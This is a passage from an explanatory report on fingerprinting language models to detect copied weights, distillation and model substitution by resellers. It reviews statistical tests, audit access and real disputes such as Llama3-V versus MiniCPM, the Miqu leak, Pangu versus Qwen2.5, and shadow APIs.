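The row for distilled students matters most to a model's owner. These students had learned to imitate their teachers but scored no higher than unrelated models, so the signature can distinguish copied weights from copied behaviour. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of public fine-tuned models, the signature score changed by less than one part in ten million, while plain cosine similarity fell by more than 93%.

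The formal statistical evidence is much weaker than the scores make it appear. If a suspect scores higher than *n* independent controls, the p-value can be no lower than 1/(*n* + 1), which is 1/8 for the seven LLaMA-2 controls. The size of the gap is more persuasive, since CodeLlama scored about 800 times higher than the closest control. The method also requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same width. In an experiment on a small network, an attacker pushed the score down to the threshold while reducing performance by only 1.5%, though getting reliably below it reduced performance by 12%. Nobody has reported how much performance an attacker would lose with a large language model.

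*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) works around the shortage of controls by simulating copies of the models that would be just as likely as the originals if the two had started from separate random weights. If the real pair is more alike than all of 999 simulated pairs, the p-value is 0.001. The p-value is valid whatever data the models were trained on, which rules out the most common innocent explanation, that they learned from similar data. The test correctly identified every related pair among 21 open models. These exact p-values depend on assumptions about how the models were built and trained. A second version of the test, designed for adversarial cases, does not need those assumptions.

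Some comparison methods give high scores to unrelated models. REEF, which compares models' internal states, scored some of the 90 unrelated pairs in the AWM study above 95 out of 100. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found that separately trained models in one series, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, have similar patterns of large and small values in their weight matrices. They consider AWM's low scores for such pairs a failing. In a theft case, however, a low score is correct because neither model inherited the other's weights. An expert witness should therefore know whether a method detects inherited weights or a shared training recipe.

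### Getting access to the weights

A behavioural match too weak to prove theft might still help a model's owner gather enough evidence to bring an American civil case. Each side can then demand relevant evidence before trial, and a judge can restrict sensitive material to outside experts, as judges often do with source code. A regulator needs a law that lets it inspect models, and a law written for safety may not let it settle ownership disputes. Two companies can also agree on an auditor, either when a dispute arises or in an earlier contract. None of these options works if the suspect is beyond the reach of the court, the regulator or the contract.

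The inspection could be short. An auditor could load both models onto a machine that neither company controls, run the comparison and release only the score. For the models tested, the AWM comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card. Neither AWM nor a residual signature needs training data or customer records.

A company might instead prove its innocence without showing anyone its weights. Under HuRef's scheme, the developer computes the fingerprint privately, converts it into a picture of a dog, and publishes the picture with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation was correct but reveals nothing else about the weights. Related models produce similar pictures. Xu and Sheng argue that their refusal-vector hash would be easier to prove because its calculation is much shorter than one that produces a picture.

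A dishonest operator could still show the auditor a different model from the one it sells, or use a different model for the proof. The auditor should send the same questions to the inspected weights and to the live service, under the same settings, and check that the answers agree. This is the reseller problem, which behavioural tests such as KBF handle much better than detecting descent.

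## What has behavioural evidence shown in real disputes?

Two of the best-known disputes over copied language models concerned models that anyone could download, so the accusers could compare weights and files as well as answers.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024, two Stanford University students and a third developer announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They claimed it cost only $500 to train and outperformed much larger models such as GPT-4V. Internet users soon noticed its resemblance to MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open-source model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. Because MiniCPM was free to download, the team was accused of plagiarism rather than theft, specifically of presenting a lightly altered copy as its own work.

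The most striking evidence was behavioural. ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, Chinese texts that China Daily dates to the Warring States period (475–221 BC). Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor on the MiniCPM team, said the team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and had never published the data. According to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, he also said that Llama3-V had the same ability as the team's model and that "even the error examples are the same".

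Overlapping web data cannot easily explain this, because the annotated slips were never on the web. Stemma also relies on shared mistakes, but it has to check that unrelated models do not make them too, whereas here few unrelated models could have read the texts at all. Distillation is harder to rule out, because a student trained on MiniCPM's readings of the slips might have picked up the same errors.

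The files and weights made distillation an unlikely explanation. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* reported that Llama3-V had the same structure and configuration file as MiniCPM. IT Services Circle's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* added that the weights seemed to differ only by a little random noise. The second account is a reposted blog article, so it is weaker evidence than a published comparison would be.

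Random noise does little to hide where a model's weights came from. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, added noise to the part of Llama-3.2-3B that converts tokens into numbers. When the noise was a tenth of the typical size of the weights, the model's score on the MMLU exam questions fell only from 54.1% to 53.7%, but the altered weights still had a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the originals. Noise as large as the weights lowered the similarity to 0.707, still far above that of unrelated weights, and reduced the exam score to 26%, about the level of guessing.

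The Llama3-V team first replied that its work predated MiniCPM's release and that it had reused only the tokenizer, according to Java Tech Enthusiast's *Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?* A shared tokenizer could explain some matching files, but not an ability to read the bamboo slips.

The team withdrew the model within a week of its launch. The two students, Aksh Garg and Siddharth Sharma, apologised and admitted that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's, as the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* reported. They said the third developer, Mustafa Aljadery, had written the code and they had helped promote it. Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Laboratory, condemned the plagiarism.

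The reported apologies concern the architecture and the missing credit, not the weights. The team conceded so quickly that the behavioural evidence was never tested against a determined defence. The test also depended on knowing what to ask. Zhang and Goldstein point out that outsiders may not know which questions would expose a copy, but a model's developer knows which rare material it used in training. The developer could keep some of that material private to use as probes, although fine-tuning might erase what the model had learned from it.

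### The Miqu leak

Behaviour also raised the first suspicions about Miqu, the leaked Mistral model. An anonymous user posted it on Hugging Face in January 2024. People who tried it noticed that it used Mistral's prompt format and that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, then available only through an API.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an older model. Nobody had to prove the match, because Mistral recognised the model and had no reason to deny owning it.

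Mensch also said that Mistral had made this model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. A weight comparison could therefore have matched Miqu to Llama 2, correctly identifying an ancestor but not the company whose model had leaked. To identify that company, an examiner would need to compare Miqu with both Llama 2 and Mistral's model and check which was closer.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, an account called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) on GitHub. The paper alleges that Huawei built the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying an ordinary model's weights into a mixture-of-experts model and training it further. The paper also introduced the PDF method, which later did well on LeaFBench.

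This was not a behavioural claim. Yoon and colleagues did not compare the models' answers, since both sets of weights were public. For every layer, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices. This gives four curves per model, showing how the spread of the weights changes with depth. They then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves:

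| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most pairs among the 12 models in the wider comparison had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. The method also gave sensible results for models with a known history. Llama-3.1-70B and a version fine-tuned by Nvidia had almost identical curves, and a Qwen mixture-of-experts model had curves close to those of the smaller model that Alibaba upcycled to make it. Pangu also resembled Qwen2.5-14B in its feed-forward layers, whereas two Qwen models differed substantially in those layers.

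Correlation measures only how similar the shapes of the curves are, so a high value is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose the standard deviations in three layers are 0.020, 0.024 and 0.028 in one model, and 0.041, 0.047 and 0.056 in another. The second model's values are about twice as large, but the correlation is 0.99 because both curves rise with depth. Real models have many more layers, but if the spread changes gradually from one layer to the next, each extra layer adds little independent evidence.

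In the paper's own results, pairs of Qwen models also reached correlations of about 0.9, perhaps because Alibaba trained them in similar ways. Similar training is a less natural explanation for models from two different companies, but a correlation of 0.927 does not rule it out.

Yoon and colleagues went beyond the question of inherited weights, accusing Huawei of possibly fabricating its technical report and writing that the model's main contributors were probably aware of misconduct. Correlations between weights cannot show what those people knew. The paper is also careless in places, giving Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another. Its authorship is also uncertain. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost, described an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

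Huawei's published code files still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". This suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a company can reuse open-source code and still train its own weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, saying it had not made Pangu by further training another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had developed Pangu independently on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using other open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* reported that an anonymous person who claimed to work for Huawei then alleged on GitHub that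 the company had used other developers' models to catch up with its rivals.

The original analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. The dispute did not produce an agreed answer. Shao and colleagues cite it as a practical use of fingerprinting, but say only that Pangu "may have been developed" from Qwen2.5. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models, including Pangu, and still listed Pangu's origin as unclear.

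Better tests exist for a case like this. Pangu and Qwen use different tokenizers, which can make their weights harder to compare. Zhang and Goldstein tested their method on this problem by discarding the part of Qwen2.5-0.5B that represents its vocabulary and retraining the model with another tokenizer. After 3.3 billion tokens of training, the method linked the retrained model to the original with a p-value of 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. That figure depends on assumptions about how unrelated weights behave, but comparing weights tests inheritance much more directly than correlating curves does. Pangu's weights are public, so a neutral examiner could run several such tests without Huawei's help.

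### Do resellers serve the models they advertise?

The largest use of behavioural fingerprints on disputed services has been to investigate model substitution rather than theft. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", which resell access to commercial models in regions where the developers do not offer it. These services do not disclose where they send customers' requests.

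Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services by searching the code that accompanies research papers. The services appeared in 187 papers, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17. If a service supplies the wrong model, a published result about GPT-5, for instance, may describe a different model.

The researchers tested three of the services between September and December 2025, with eight models on each. They used LLMmap to identify the model behind each of these 24 endpoints. Eleven (45.8%) failed because LLMmap named a different model from the one advertised. On three more, it named the right model, but the answers were unusually far from those of the official API. The 11 failures were of several kinds:

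| What LLMmap named instead | Endpoints | Advertised model → match |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | 4 | GPT-5 → GLM-4-9B (two services); GPT-4o mini → Qwen2.5-7B; DeepSeek-Chat → Gemma 2 9B |
| A non-reasoning model from the same developer | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner → DeepSeek-Chat (two services) |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o; GPT-5 mini → GPT-5; Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Flash (two services) |
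| Another version of the same model | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat → DeepSeek-V3-0324 |

The first two rows fit the suspicion that resellers save money by serving cheaper models. The third fits less well, since a reseller has little reason to provide a better model than the customer ordered. LLMmap may have confused closely related models, as it did in its developers' tests, or a reseller may have moved customers to a newer version without changing the label.

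In the most dramatic result, LLMmap matched two endpoints offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, but this identification is probably wrong. The endpoints scored only two to eight percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved just 3.3% of the same problems, so GLM-4-9B was almost certainly not answering them. LLMmap names the nearest model in its collection even when the match is poor, as it was in both cases. The two services may still have altered GPT-5 or sent some requests elsewhere.

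The endpoint's match with Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing because the endpoint also did much worse than the official GPT-4o mini on AIME. On another set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9% and the official GPT-4o mini 44.6%, so an auditor who used only those questions might have missed the substitution.

To estimate LLMmap's error rate, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three honest and three with a substituted model. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed the substitutions in 5%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the 11 failures. But the error rate could be higher on real services, which may add hidden instructions.

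Zhang and colleagues used Model Equality Testing as a second check, and it reported a difference from the official API in 40 of 66 comparisons. But hidden instructions affect this test. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that it wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time when an honest provider only added a system prompt.

Wang and colleagues' own method had a false positive rate of 7% under the same conditions. AgentProv offers a model several equivalent tools, such as three programs for creating a calendar entry, and records which one it chooses. It repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations and compares how often each tool was chosen. Its digest is built from these choices, which can stay the same even when a system prompt changes the wording of an answer.

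AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs formed from 36 models, including models in the same family, so it would probably also treat a fine-tuned copy as a different model. Its distances still contain some information about descent. Each of three Hermes models, which share a fine-tuning recipe but have different base models, was closer to its own base than to the other two. Three models are too few to show whether an owner could rely on this.

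Customers can also have good reason to complain when the fingerprint is correct. LLMmap recognised Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three resellers' services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.8% through the official API to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money.

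Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers, fearing that this would change how the services behaved, so there is no reply from them to consider. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the paper appeared. The researchers treat a fingerprint match as support for a claim of substitution, not as proof, and do not infer that an operator intended to deceive anyone.

### Accusations of distillation

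When the leading American developers accused others in February 2026 of distilling their models, they relied on their own records of accounts and queries. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

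OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google's threat intelligence group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to draw out Gemini's reasoning.

Such account records can be better evidence of who sent the queries than a behavioural match, and they do not depend on how similar two independently trained models might be. But they show only what the accused company collected. To show that a particular released model learned from those answers, an accuser would also need evidence from the model, such as a watermark or the relative probability of the teacher's answers. Outsiders cannot check the account records, because the accusing company holds them.

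Resellers make the records harder to interpret. A reseller that pools its customers' requests can mix a distiller's queries with those of researchers and ordinary users under its own accounts.
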